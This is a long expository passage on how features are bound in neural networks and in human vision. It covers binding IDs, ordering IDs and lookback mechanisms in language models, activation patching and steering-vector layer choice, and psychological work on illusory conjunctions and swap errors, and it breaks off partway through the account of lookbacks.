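# How concepts become bound across a model's layers, and where to intervene

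## What binding, layers and steering are

Binding joins features that belong to the same thing. A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same four features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The pictures differ only in which colour goes with which shape, and a system that does not represent this difference has not bound the features. Assigning a feature to the wrong object is a binding error. Psychologists call such errors in people illusory conjunctions.

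Simple addition is enough to cause the trouble. Suppose a network has one vector (a list of numbers) for each feature, and stores a scene by adding up the vectors of everything in it. The first scene becomes

red + square + blue + circle

and the swapped scene becomes

blue + square + red + circle.

Order doesn't affect a sum, so the two results are identical. A later computation that has only the sum cannot recover which colour went with which shape. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, call this the superposition catastrophe, a term they take from Christoph von der Malsburg.

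Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on what the sum lacks. They describe each scene twice. A feature code F lists which features are present, and an object code O lists which combinations of features are present. The binding information in a representation Z, beyond what the features explain, is then

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z),

the bits that Z holds about the objects minus the bits it holds about the features. Take a world where only the two scenes above ever occur, equally often. The feature code never varies, so there is nothing to learn from it. The object code has two possible values, which makes one bit, and the sum holds none of that bit. A network needs something extra to hold it, such as a separate slot for each object or a tag that marks what belongs together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities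 in Context?*, found tags of this sort, which they named binding IDs, in language models.

### Formation and assignment

"Binding" a concept can mean either formation or assignment. In formation, a model joins several features or pieces of text into one concept. For example, a language model may receive the word "table" as two fragments, "ta" and "ble", and must join them before it can use anything it has learned about tables. In assignment, a model ties an attribute (a property, such as loving pie) to one entity (the thing described, such as Ann) rather than another. If Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, a model can have a good concept of pie and still mistakenly assign the love of pie to Pete.

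So evidence about formation does not necessarily apply to assignment, or vice versa. The term "binding" was already ambiguous before language models. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* reports that Feldman, reviewing the neuroscience, split "the binding problem" into four: coordination, the subjective unity of perception, the binding of visual features, and the binding of variables, such as words in a sentence structure. Greff and colleagues make a distinction similar to the one between formation and assignment. They separate segregation, which divides raw input into entities, from representation, which keeps the features of those entities apart.

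### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token has a position in the sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector passes through a stack of layers, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back on. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step as

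h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h_0 is the token's starting vector. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is an activation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so a change at layer 10 can still matter at layer 20. Because the stream is a sum, transformers also face the red-square problem. If two objects share a position, the plain sum of their features does not show which features belong to which object.

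Each layer has two parts, an MLP and attention. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Attention copies information between positions. Each attention head computes a weight for every available position, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the language models discussed here, attention copies information only from earlier positions to later ones. In "Ann loves pie", information about Ann can reach the position of "pie", but information about pie can't reach the position of "Ann", so any record of the pair has to be at "pie" or later.

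After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

We can picture the whole run as a grid with a row for each position and a column for each layer. An intervention site is a cell, or a set of cells, where someone changes the activations. Since models have different numbers of layers, researchers often compare sites by normalised depth, the layer's index divided by the index of the last layer. Layer 20 in a model whose layers run from 0 to 27 has a normalised depth of 20/27, or about 0.74.

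### Reading activations and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from one layer's activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the common form, logistic regression, which multiplies the activation by learned weights to get a single number and converts it into a probability that the concept is present. High accuracy shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

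The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer to see which token the model would output if processing stopped there, so it needs no training. It suits concepts that have a word of their own. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, notes that credibility or moral valence do not project cleanly onto the vocabulary, so the lens works poorly for them. A token that ranks high at layer 10 may also be overwritten later, and information that later layers rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

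To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something. In activation patching they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with three runs:

1. Run the model on a source prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a matching target prompt about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome".
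3. Run the target prompt again, but at one layer and position put in the saved activation from the source run.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the transplanted activation was sufficient to bring the source answer into the new context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. In the demonstration, transplanting the activation at layer 20, at the token "Tower", switches the answer to "Paris", even though the logit lens ranks "France" first there and "Paris" third. The lens ranking doesn't measure the activation's causal effect.

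Patching also gives the clearest evidence that formation and assignment can happen at different depths. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split ordinary words into two fragments and checked whether a late layer of Llama 2-7B produced the same vector as it did for the intact word. "Po" plus "or" matched "poor" well, while "err" plus "or" matched "error" badly. They then replaced the failed word's attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) with that of the successful word, the source. Over 6,409 such pairs, this single replacement moved the late-layer vector 53% of the way to a successful reconstruction of the source word. Across twelve models, the joining of fragments was concentrated in the first 6–30% of layers.

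Assignment appears in much later layers than word-building. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models lists of facts like "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?", and patched the residual stream at the final token. In gemma-2-2b-it, which has 26 layers, the information that picks out the right entity gathered at that token in layers 16–18, a normalised depth of about 0.64 to 0.72. The comparison with word-building is loose, because the experiments used different models and this one detected retrieval of the pair, which may happen well after the model first ties the two together. Still, the layers where a model builds words are the wrong place to look for where it sorts out who loves what.

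Steering is a less specific kind of change than patching. It adds a direction that stands for a concept in general, and the most common way to find that direction is the difference of means. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe the procedure. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompts, one that shows the behaviour (flattery, say) and one that does not. Run them all through the model, average the activations at a chosen layer for each group, and subtract:

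v = mean(a⁺) − mean(a⁻).

The result v is the steering vector. While the model works on a new prompt, add it to the residual stream at the same layer:

h ← h + αv.

The number α sets the strength of steering. With α = 1, an activation at the average of the negative examples moves to the average of the positive ones. A negative α pushes the activation away from the behaviour. The same α can mean different things in different studies. Hundia and colleagues add v without rescaling it and try strengths from 1 to 10. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) first rescale the vector to the length of the activation, so an α of 0.12 adds a vector 12% as long as the activation.

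The usual way to choose a layer is a layer sweep, which repeats the same probe or intervention at every layer and compares the results. Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs for every behaviour in every model, with each run covering a whole set of test questions. A sweep with probes finds the probe-best layer, where a classifier reads the concept most accurately. A sweep with steering vectors finds the steer-best layer, where adding the vector changes the output most. The two layers may differ, so a probe sweep is not a substitute for a steering sweep, although it takes less compute. A steering sweep also needs a control, such as the random vectors of equal size that Wang and colleagues inject. Without one, a large effect at some layer may only mean that the model is easily disturbed there.

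### Timesteps and commitment

In a diffusion model, the intervention site includes a timestep as well as a layer and a position. A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and gradually removes it over a series of timesteps, guided by the prompt, and the network runs again at every step. Some language models produce text by a similar process, and *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) describes steering them with a strength that varies from step to step.

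Timing matters because of commitment, the point after which a given intervention no longer changes the outcome. This point can differ between interventions. For example, a direct edit to the activations may still work after a change of prompt has stopped working.

Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measure commitment this way in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. They start an image model on the prompt "a realistic photo of a person", switch to "a realistic photo of an old person" at some timestep, and use a second model to check whether the finished picture shows an old person. Repeating this with many switching times and noise patterns gives the probability that a concept will still appear in the picture if introduced at a given time.

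Other studies use "commitment" for something they measure in the model without trying to change it. Wang and colleagues track "vocabulary commitment" across layers, using the logit lens to see how highly the word for the target emotion ranks. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when, during text generation, the model's probabilities over the possible answers settle, and finds that they do so before the answer appears. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also follows written reasoning, but it requests a direct answer at successive points and looks for the earliest point from which every later answer is correct. That point comes near the end. The two findings on text are compatible because the probabilities can settle early on a wrong answer, which only the first measure counts as commitment. Neither finding establishes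 when an intervention would stop working.

### Where to intervene

The practical question is where in this grid to add a steering vector so that it changes the output as intended. A vector that works well at one layer may do almost nothing at another, and a full sweep for every concept in every model is expensive. Researchers have proposed three different answers:

- Steer in a shared band of middle-to-late layers, which Wang and colleagues place at a normalised depth of 0.48 to 0.74 in the three models they tested.
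- Measure each concept first and let the measurement choose its layer, as both Billa and Hundia and colleagues recommend, each with a different measure.
- Give up the search for a single best layer, because concepts take shape over one or more stretches of depth, as Henry found, and in some models suppressing a concept works about equally well at many layers.

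## Binding in human vision and the dispute over whether it is a separate step

Anyone who looks for the layer where a model binds features assumes that binding is a separate stage, after the model has detected the features. Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed two such stages for human vision in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. They argued that people first register simple features such as colour and orientation, automatically and across the whole visual field at once, and that joining these features into objects comes later and requires attention.

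Hitch, Allen and Baddeley (2019), in *Attention and binding in visual working memory*, describe the first stage as producing a set of maps, each of which records where features of one kind, such as colours or shapes, occur. When a person attends to a location, the visual system joins the features recorded there into one object. Features elsewhere stay unbound and can combine at random, although expectation rules out some combinations, such as a blue sun.

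### Searching for combinations

The first evidence came from timing people as they searched. In one of Treisman and Gelade's experiments, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. Every other letter shared either its colour or its shape with the target, so only the combination identified it. In a second condition they looked for a blue letter or an S, which they could identify by a single feature. The displays held 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters.

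When the target was present, each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search for a combination and 3.1 milliseconds to the search for a feature, so going from 1 letter to 30 added about 830 milliseconds and 90 milliseconds respectively. When there was no green T, each extra letter added 67.1 milliseconds to the combination search, a little over twice as much. That ratio fits people checking letters one by one and stopping when they find the target, which on average happens about halfway through. With a single letter on the screen, combinations took no longer than features, so the extra time arose only when there were other objects whose features could get mixed up with the target's.

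Treisman and Gelade tested whether the green T was hard to find simply because it resembled everything around it. They had people search for a medium-sized ellipse among smaller and larger ones, which it also resembled, but size alone identified it. Searches were slow, sometimes taking about three seconds, but when the target was present the times didn't rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses. Similarity did affect the speed of the search for combinations. Each extra letter added 55.1 milliseconds when the colours and shapes were hard to tell apart and 20.5 when they were easy to tell apart.

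Later experiments weakened the link between slow search and binding. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* (Dent, Allen and colleagues, 2012) lists several combinations that people find quickly, such as a moving X among still Xs and moving Os, or a red vertical bar when the colours and orientations differ enough. One explanation, guided search, is that the visual system boosts everything red and everything vertical, adds up the boosts at each location, and sends attention to the highest total. A red vertical bar gets two boosts and its neighbours get one, so attention can land on the bar without going to the other items first. Guided search keeps Treisman and Gelade's two stages, but it means a fast search doesn't show that binding happened early.

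### Illusory conjunctions

If features start out separate, people should sometimes combine them wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, published in 1982. Henderson and McClelland (2020) describe one of the experiments in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*. Four shapes appeared briefly in two rows, with a black digit on either side. The shapes were circles or triangles, large or small, filled or hollow, and each was a different colour. A marker then showed which shape to report. People had to name the digits first and prioritise them, which was meant to spread their attention across the display and stop them from focusing on any single shape.

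A person who guesses wrongly will sometimes name another item's colour by chance. Treisman and Schmidt therefore counted both conjunction errors, in which the person reported a feature that belonged to another item, and feature errors, in which the reported feature was nowhere in the display. They inferred illusory conjunctions only where conjunction errors outnumbered feature errors.

Henderson and McClelland's experiments show how the correction works. A person sees two letters in different colours, drawn from four possible colours, and reports the colour of one letter. Someone who only guesses will name the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and an absent colour half of the time. So guessing produces the other letter's colour once for every two times it produces an absent colour. Suppose someone names an absent colour 20 times and the other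 letter's colour 30 times. Guessing accounts for about 10 of the 30, and the remaining 20 need another explanation.

Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt (2019) report in *The eye that binds* that Treisman and Schmidt found a substantial proportion of conjunction errors across five experiments of this type. Treisman and Gelade note that in earlier work with schematic faces, people made conjunction errors on about 20% of trials when they answered too quickly.

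The role of attention is harder to establish than the errors themselves. The excess of conjunction errors disappeared when Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digit task, as the theory predicts. But without the digits, people also had less to remember, and they knew in advance where the target would appear. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) tried to remove such differences in *Illusory conjunctions*, and found more conjunction errors than feature errors whether or not people had a second task.

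Henderson and McClelland add that most published illusory conjunctions involve items close together. They attribute many of these to crowding, in which neighbouring items interfere with each other away from the centre of gaze. Such errors occur even when the display stays up for 15 seconds. They also found errors between letters on opposite sides of the centre of gaze, which crowding can't explain, but only under much stricter conditions. These errors depended on whether the target letter lay next to a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. It made little difference whether the other letter fell within the region that people were attending to. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which attention works like a spotlight and only the features inside it get mixed up. Faulty memory wasn't the whole cause, because the errors became rarer but did not vanish when people reported the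 letter before the digits.

Brain damage can make misbinding much more frequent. Dent and colleagues describe patients with damage to the parietal cortex on both sides of the brain, a region that helps to direct attention to locations. When such a patient sees a red X and a green O, he may report a red O, wrongly pairing a colour and a shape that are both present. The best-known case is R.M., whom Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described in 1995. These errors fit feature integration theory well, since it holds that attention to a location is responsible for the pairing. However, these patients have other severe problems with perception, so the damage doesn't isolate binding.

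### Swap errors in memory

People also misassign features when they remember a scene. In a typical experiment, they see several coloured items, wait a moment, and then reproduce the colour of the item at a given location. Giving the colour of a different item is called a swap error. Bays (2016), in *Evaluating and excluding swap errors in analogue tests of working memory*, reanalysed more than 100,000 trials from nine studies. Swap errors rose from under 2% of responses with two items to 37% with eight.

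An earlier meta-analysis had put the figure for eight items at 16.5%. The difference comes from how one separates swaps from guesses and imprecise answers. Older methods assumed a particular shape for the spread of imprecise answers, and could mistake swaps for random guesses if the assumption was wrong. Bays avoided the assumption. Let R be a measure of how tightly answers cluster around the true value of whichever item the person is reporting. If the person reports item k with probability p_k, then answers will cluster around item k's value with strength p_k × R. The probabilities add up to 1, so these strengths add up to R, and

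p_cued = (clustering around the cued item) / (sum of the clustering around every item).

The unknown R cancels out, and the swap rate is 1 − p_cued.

Bays also found that people were most likely to report the item nearest to the one they should have reported. This suggests that they confused the locations, and had not necessarily forgotten which colour went with which location. McMaster, Tomić and colleagues tested this idea directly in *Swap errors in visual working memory are fully explained by cue-feature variability* (2022). Ten people saw six ellipses for two seconds, then saw a line at the angle of one of them and had to report where that ellipse had been. Rounder ellipses, whose angles are harder to remember, led to more swaps.

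The researchers then tested whether imprecise memory for angle could explain all the swaps. They measured the imprecision separately, by giving people a location and asking for the angle, and used it to simulate how often the wrong ellipse would seem the best match to the line. The simulation predicted the swap rates accurately. On this account, the person remembers every pairing of angle and location correctly but looks up the wrong one. A language model's wrong answer could likewise come from storing the wrong pairing or from looking up the wrong one.

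Researchers also disagree about whether memory has a separate store for pairings. *New perspectives on binding in visual working memory* (Schneegans and Bays, 2018) reviews experiments in which people remembered pairings less well than single features, and notes that attempts to repeat them gave mixed results. Counting backwards while remembering hurts memory for pairings no more than memory for single features. In support of a separate store, Hitch and colleagues found that when items appear one after another, people lose the pairings of earlier items faster than their colours or shapes. Schneegans and Bays favour models without a separate store, in which single neurons respond to combinations, such as a certain colour at a certain location. In these models, noise in the neurons' activity causes swap errors without the loss of a separate record of the pairing.

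### How neurons might bind features

A neuron that responds only to red squares keeps the colour and the shape together, but covering every combination this way would take a great many neurons. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten textures and ten directions of motion make 10,000 combinations, and each might occur anywhere in view. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) suggests that the brain has dedicated neurons for some combinations and uses a slower, more flexible process for the rest.

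*Binding is a local problem for natural objects and scenes* (VanRullen, Reddy and Li, 2005) gives evidence for a split of this kind between familiar and arbitrary objects. In one experiment, people compared five small letters at the centre of the screen, which kept their attention occupied, while also judging whether a photograph off to one side contained an animal. On some trials a second animal picture appeared, which they were supposed to ignore. It interfered strongly when it was about 3 degrees of visual angle from the photograph, and little or not at all at 8 degrees. If people had only been detecting animal features anywhere in view, the distant picture would have misled them too.

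In another experiment people saw two pictures and judged whether they belonged to the same category. VanRullen and colleagues set the viewing time so that people recognised a single picture 85% of the time. The answer about a pair is right if both recognitions are right or both are wrong, so without any interference people should score

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745,

or about 75%. They came close to this with scenes and faces that were far apart, and fell short when the pictures were close together. With rotated letters and two-coloured discs they fell short at either distance. VanRullen and colleagues suggest that dedicated groups of neurons bind natural objects. These neurons don't need attention, but they run into trouble when two objects are close together. Arbitrary combinations need attention wherever they are. Only five people took part in the main version of this experiment, one of them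 an author.

Neuroscientists have two main theories of how the flexible process works. In the older one, binding by synchrony, neurons that respond to the same object fire at the same time, and neurons that respond to another object fire at different times. The timing serves as a tag, much as binding IDs do in language models. The theory is attractive because the brain could tag several objects at once, and a neuron's firing rate would remain free to carry other information. Early evidence also supported it. Neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats, the first cortical area to process an image, synchronised more strongly when they responded to one long bar than to two short ones.

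Roelfsema argues that later findings rule out the theory that neurons bind features by firing in synchrony. Synchrony in the fast rhythms that the theory relies on fades to nothing over a few millimetres of cortex, but neurons that respond to the head and legs of one giraffe can be centimetres apart. In a direct test, monkeys mentally traced one curve and ignored another. Neurons responding to the same curve were no more synchronised than neurons responding to different curves, and one monkey's neurons did not synchronise at all. Mice detected artificial bursts of activity in their visual cortex equally well whether the extra spikes arrived together or were spread over 100 milliseconds.

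Roelfsema prefers the rival theory, binding by enhanced firing rate, in which all the neurons that respond to the attended object fire faster than the rest. When monkeys trace a curve, this extra activity starts at one end and spreads along it. Causal evidence comes from mice. When researchers silenced their visual cortex just after its first response to an image, the mice could still detect a pattern on a plain grey background but could no longer pick out a figure from a textured one. The theory's main limitation is that enhanced firing can bind only one object at a time. Bright objects also make neurons fire faster, but some neurons respond to brightness and hardly at all to attention, so the brain could tell the causes apart by comparing these neurons with those that attention does affect.

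The firing-rate theory has the better evidence of the two. But Roelfsema, who advocates it, did some of the experiments himself, and the clearest results are about how parts of a curve or figure are joined. They are weaker evidence about how a colour is tied to a shape.

### Is there a problem to solve?

Some researchers think both theories answer a question that psychologists created. Vincent Di Lollo called the binding problem ill-posed in 2012, and Jeremy Wolfe replied in its defence. Scholte and de Haan have since made the fullest case against the problem in *Beyond binding* (2025), arguing that the visual cortex never separates colour, shape and motion, so it has nothing to put back together.

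Much of Scholte and de Haan's evidence concerns brain damage. Dent and colleagues treated patients who had lost only colour vision, or only the perception of motion, as convincing evidence that partly separate systems handle different features. Scholte and de Haan re-examined the famous cases and found that the patients had other problems as well. L.M., the standard example of motion blindness, also had trouble with some shapes and with copying complex figures. Scholte and de Haan also cite their own study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight visual features, including colour, shape and motion. Damage to the supposed colour and motion areas was not consistently associated with problems in seeing colour or motion. The study did find the expected link between damage to early visual areas and blind regions in the visual field, so its methods could detect a real effect.

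Recordings from healthy brains are consistent with this, since neurons usually respond to several features at once. Scholte and de Haan add that features in nature come in predictable groups, such as the colour and texture of a fruit. They argue that illusory conjunctions arise mainly when experimenters briefly flash arbitrary combinations of features, and so reflect the experimental setup more than normal vision.

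This is strong evidence against the idea that each feature has its own area of cortex, but it doesn't settle the binding problem. Neurons that respond to both colour and shape still lose the pairing if they merely add the two responses, as a sum of feature vectors does. To preserve the pairing, some neurons must respond to the combination, or at least to features at particular locations.

Two other findings count against the strongest version of the argument. Scholte and de Haan say that deep neural networks avoid the problem because they never separate features, but when Roelfsema asked the image generator DALL·E 2 for a blue zebra, a green tree and a red giraffe, it made the zebra red and the giraffe blue. Models that read images make similar errors. People also misbind features when the display is not brief. In *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual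 features*, Crayen, Treue and Esghaei (2024) had people report which way dots of one colour were moving at the side of the screen, on trials lasting up to 15 seconds. Their answers matched the true direction 69% of the time when dots of that colour in the centre moved the same way, and 44% of the time when the central dots moved the opposite way. But moving dots are as artificial as coloured letters, so this result doesn't answer Scholte and de Haan's point about natural scenes.

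The two sides moved closer in 2026. Pieter Roelfsema and Thomas Serre objected that people generally need to bind features across separate maps to see coherent objects. Scholte and de Haan (2026), in a reply also titled *Beyond binding*, accepted that areas of cortex specialise, but only in that they respond more strongly to some features while still carrying information about others. They also agreed that the brain needs an explicit binding process, using attention and feedback, when the usual regularities fail or when a task requires judging a relation. For example, people need this process to work out whose hand they are seeing, but not to recognise that it is a hand.

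The remaining disagreement is about which case is normal. This matters less for language models, because the facts in a typical binding experiment are arbitrary. Nothing about Ann makes pie a more likely choice than jam, so even on Scholte and de Haan's view a model would need some explicit way to link Ann to the right food.

### Predictions for a layered network

The work on human vision suggests three predictions for artificial networks:

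1. **Single features become readable before combinations.** In a layer sweep, probes for "red" and "square" should succeed at earlier layers than a probe that tells a red square and a blue circle from the swapped scene. The comparison has to use two objects. If there is only one, a probe can detect a red square just by checking that red and square are both present. If Scholte and de Haan are right, the delay should also shrink or disappear for familiar combinations.
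2. **Errors recombine features that are present.** A model that gets the colour of the square wrong should say "blue", the circle's colour, more often than guessing would produce. If it says "green" just as often, it has probably failed to register the colours at all.
3. **Errors rise with the number and similarity of the items.** Most tasks get harder with more items, so the useful test is whether swaps in particular increase. McMaster and colleagues' results also suggest which similarity should matter most. If the question is "Who loves pie?", then "pie" is the cue, and a second person who loves tart should cause more swaps than a second person whose name resembles Ann's.

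The prediction about order is the least secure, because it depends on treating depth in a network like time in a brain. Visual areas send signals back to earlier areas, and the extra activity along a curve spreads within the same areas over time. In a single forward pass of a transformer, layer 10 cannot use anything computed at layer 20. A combination may therefore become readable late only because computing it takes that many layers.

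People can also take longer when a scene is difficult, as they did when searching 30 letters for a green T. A single pass through a network has a fixed number of layers, so a scene that slows people down would have to cause more errors in the network instead. A model can compute for longer only by running again, as language models do for each new token and diffusion models do at each timestep.

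## How language models tie attributes to the right entity

A language model that reads "Alice lives in the capital of France, and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand" should be able to answer that Bob lives in Bangkok. The link between Bob and Thailand is arbitrary, so the model has to get it from the text and keep it in its activations until the question comes. Researchers worked out which token positions store such links before they worked out which layers do.

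### Binding IDs

According to Feng and Steinhardt, who found binding IDs in 2023, a model gives both members of a pair the same tag, so "Alice" and "France" get tag 0 while "Bob" and "Thailand" get tag 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches his. The tag is a vector, and the model adds it to the vector for the item:

Γ(e, k) = f(e) + b(k).

Here f(e) represents the item e, b(k) represents tag k, and Γ(e, k) is the resulting activation. People and countries have separate versions of f and b, so matching tags can be different vectors.

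If the formula is right, averaging should isolate the tags. Take the average activation at the second country over many texts and subtract the average at the first country. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves Δ = b(1) − b(0). Adding Δ to "France" then gives it Thailand's tag,

f(France) + b(0) + [b(1) − b(0)] = f(France) + b(1),

and subtracting Δ from "Thailand" gives it France's. Feng and Steinhardt tried this in LLaMA-30b, with the people's tags as well as the countries', and scored the answers against the original text.

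| Tags swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

An accuracy near 0 means the model consistently gave the other person's country. If it had only lost the pairing, it would have been right about half the time, since there were two countries to choose from. Swapping both sets of tags made them match again and restored the right answers. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

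The tags also carry over between tasks to some extent. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in texts with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags estimated from the same task, 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes, 0.47 with tags from a task with longer attributes, and 0.31 with random vectors.

Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's activations at every layer at once, and froze the later tokens so that they could not pick up the change. The results show that the tags sit at the names and the countries (and at the token just after each name). Because the experiments changed all layers together, they don't show which layer writes a tag, or the last layer at which someone could still change it.

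A model can also answer correctly without any such tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to read sequences such as "dog cat cat", which follow the pattern ABB, and then complete a new sequence in the same pattern. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the words, they replaced the average activation for ABB with the average for ABA, again at every layer at once, and counted how often the answer flipped. The answer never flipped with a vocabulary of 50 words, but nearly always did with 500 or more. Networks trained with each word always in the same role had learned which words go where. They still scored near the maximum on similar test items, but their answers almost never flipped.

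Li and Webb found a similar dependence on varied data in a second task, where networks had to bind entities to attributes. Architecture mattered much less. A signature of binding IDs appeared even in plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. So it is worth testing whether a model uses binding IDs, even when its answers are right.

### What additive tags can and cannot do

Adding tags does not solve the red-square problem if everything ends up at one position. Give the red square tag b₁ and the blue circle tag b₂, then add up all four tagged features:

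(red + b₁) + (square + b₁) + (blue + b₂) + (circle + b₂) = red + square + blue + circle + 2b₁ + 2b₂.

Now do the same for the blue square and the red circle:

(blue + b₁) + (square + b₁) + (red + b₂) + (circle + b₂) = red + square + blue + circle + 2b₁ + 2b₂.

The totals are identical because the sum includes each tag but doesn't tie it to a particular colour. Additive tags work only while the items are at separate positions, where attention can compare one tagged item with another. Items in text are usually separate, since "Alice" and "Bob" are different tokens, but two objects in an image may fall within the same patch.

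A model that stores several items at one position therefore needs something other than a plain sum. One option is to give the items different weights. If the first object counts double, the two scenes become

2·red + 2·square + blue + circle

and

2·blue + 2·square + red + circle,

which differ. *Order by Scale* reports a mechanism of this type in a small attention-only transformer (one without MLPs), which encoded order through the relative sizes of the vectors in a sum. Larger models may use separate slots, since *Slot Machines* (2026) found information about both the current and the previous entity at single token positions.

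A plain sum is enough to tie an attribute to its entity when each position holds only one fact. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* shows this in a two-layer attention-only transformer that solves its task perfectly. Each prompt lists five to eight facts in the form "Alice lives-in Paris ,", and the model must then supply the missing item in one of them. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the project's members, traces the computation in detail.

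In the first layer, one attention head gathers "Alice" and "lives-in" at the comma that ends the fact. Together they form an address, which identifies the fact. The other head brings "Paris" to the same comma as the payload, the content to retrieve. The address is very nearly

address(entity, relation) = μ + u(entity) + v(relation),

where μ is a vector common to all addresses, and u and v are vectors for the entity and the relation. This formula explains 99.8% of the variance among 1,000 entity–relation pairs. In the second layer, attention at the final question mark compares the question with the address at every comma. The right comma got the highest score in every test prompt.

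The project's members tested whether the address controls retrieval by copying the right fact's address to the comma of a wrong fact and corrupting the original. The wrong answer's score minus the right answer's went from −24.46 to +24.49. Copying the address without corrupting the original left neither answer clearly ahead, as expected if both facts now matched the question.

Such an address can be hard to find with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear probe read the full address from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but the best single autoencoder feature for each address had an average F1 score of only 0.195, where 1 would mean that it was active for that address and no other. The score for the payload was 0.958. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) had warned that methods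 which look for meaningful features could miss relational information. Someone searching an autoencoder's features for something to steer could easily find "Paris" and miss the vector that ties Paris to Alice.

### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that binding IDs mainly encode the order in which the items appear. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven facts about what different boxes contain, such as that Box Z contains the coffee. Then they collected the activations for the boxes' letters and looked for the directions in which these varied most. The activations were arranged along one of these directions in the same order as the boxes in the list.

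Moving the activation for "Z" one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The third step gave "map" again and the fourth skipped an item, so the steps did not line up exactly with the list. Dai and colleagues explain this by treating each place in the order as a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it. To separate an item's token position from its place in the order, they also built texts with repeated facts or filler words, which shift only the token position.

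This edit was at layer 8 of 32, a normalised depth of about 0.26, so the result gives evidence about depth as well as position. The order was clearly visible at this layer but not at many others.

One number per item is not enough when each person has several attributes. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, the model has to track the relation as well as the person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that Llama3-8B-Instruct uses two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation (*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, 2026). The activations for the attributes form a grid when projected onto a plane, with "Berlin" in the cell for the second person (Jose) and the second relation ("lives in").

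The grid was clearest in layers 10–20, or a normalised depth of about 0.32 to 0.65. Moving an attribute's activation around the plane changed its score as an answer, which was highest in its own cell. Disturbing the activations within the plane cut accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect. The two studies found different depths, but they used different models, and one looked at entity tokens while the other looked at attribute tokens.

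### The lookback mechanism

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, followed ordering IDs from the start of a story to the model's answer. In one of their stories Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, answers in these steps:

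1. **Source reference.** The model marks Bob and the bottle as first of their kind, and Carla and the cup as second. These ordering IDs sit at the words themselves.
2. **Address and payload.** Attention copies the IDs for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they serve as an address. The same position also holds a payload, which at this stage is coffee's own ordering ID, "second drink".
3. **Pointer.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt.
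4. **Retrieval.** Attention at the last token compares the pointer with the addresses in the story. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention brings back the payload.

The last token now holds "second drink" but not yet the word "coffee". A second lookback retrieves the word, with "second drink" as the pointer, the same ID at "coffee" as the address, and the word itself as the payload. In each lookback, the model copies the same information to two positions and later uses one copy to find the other.

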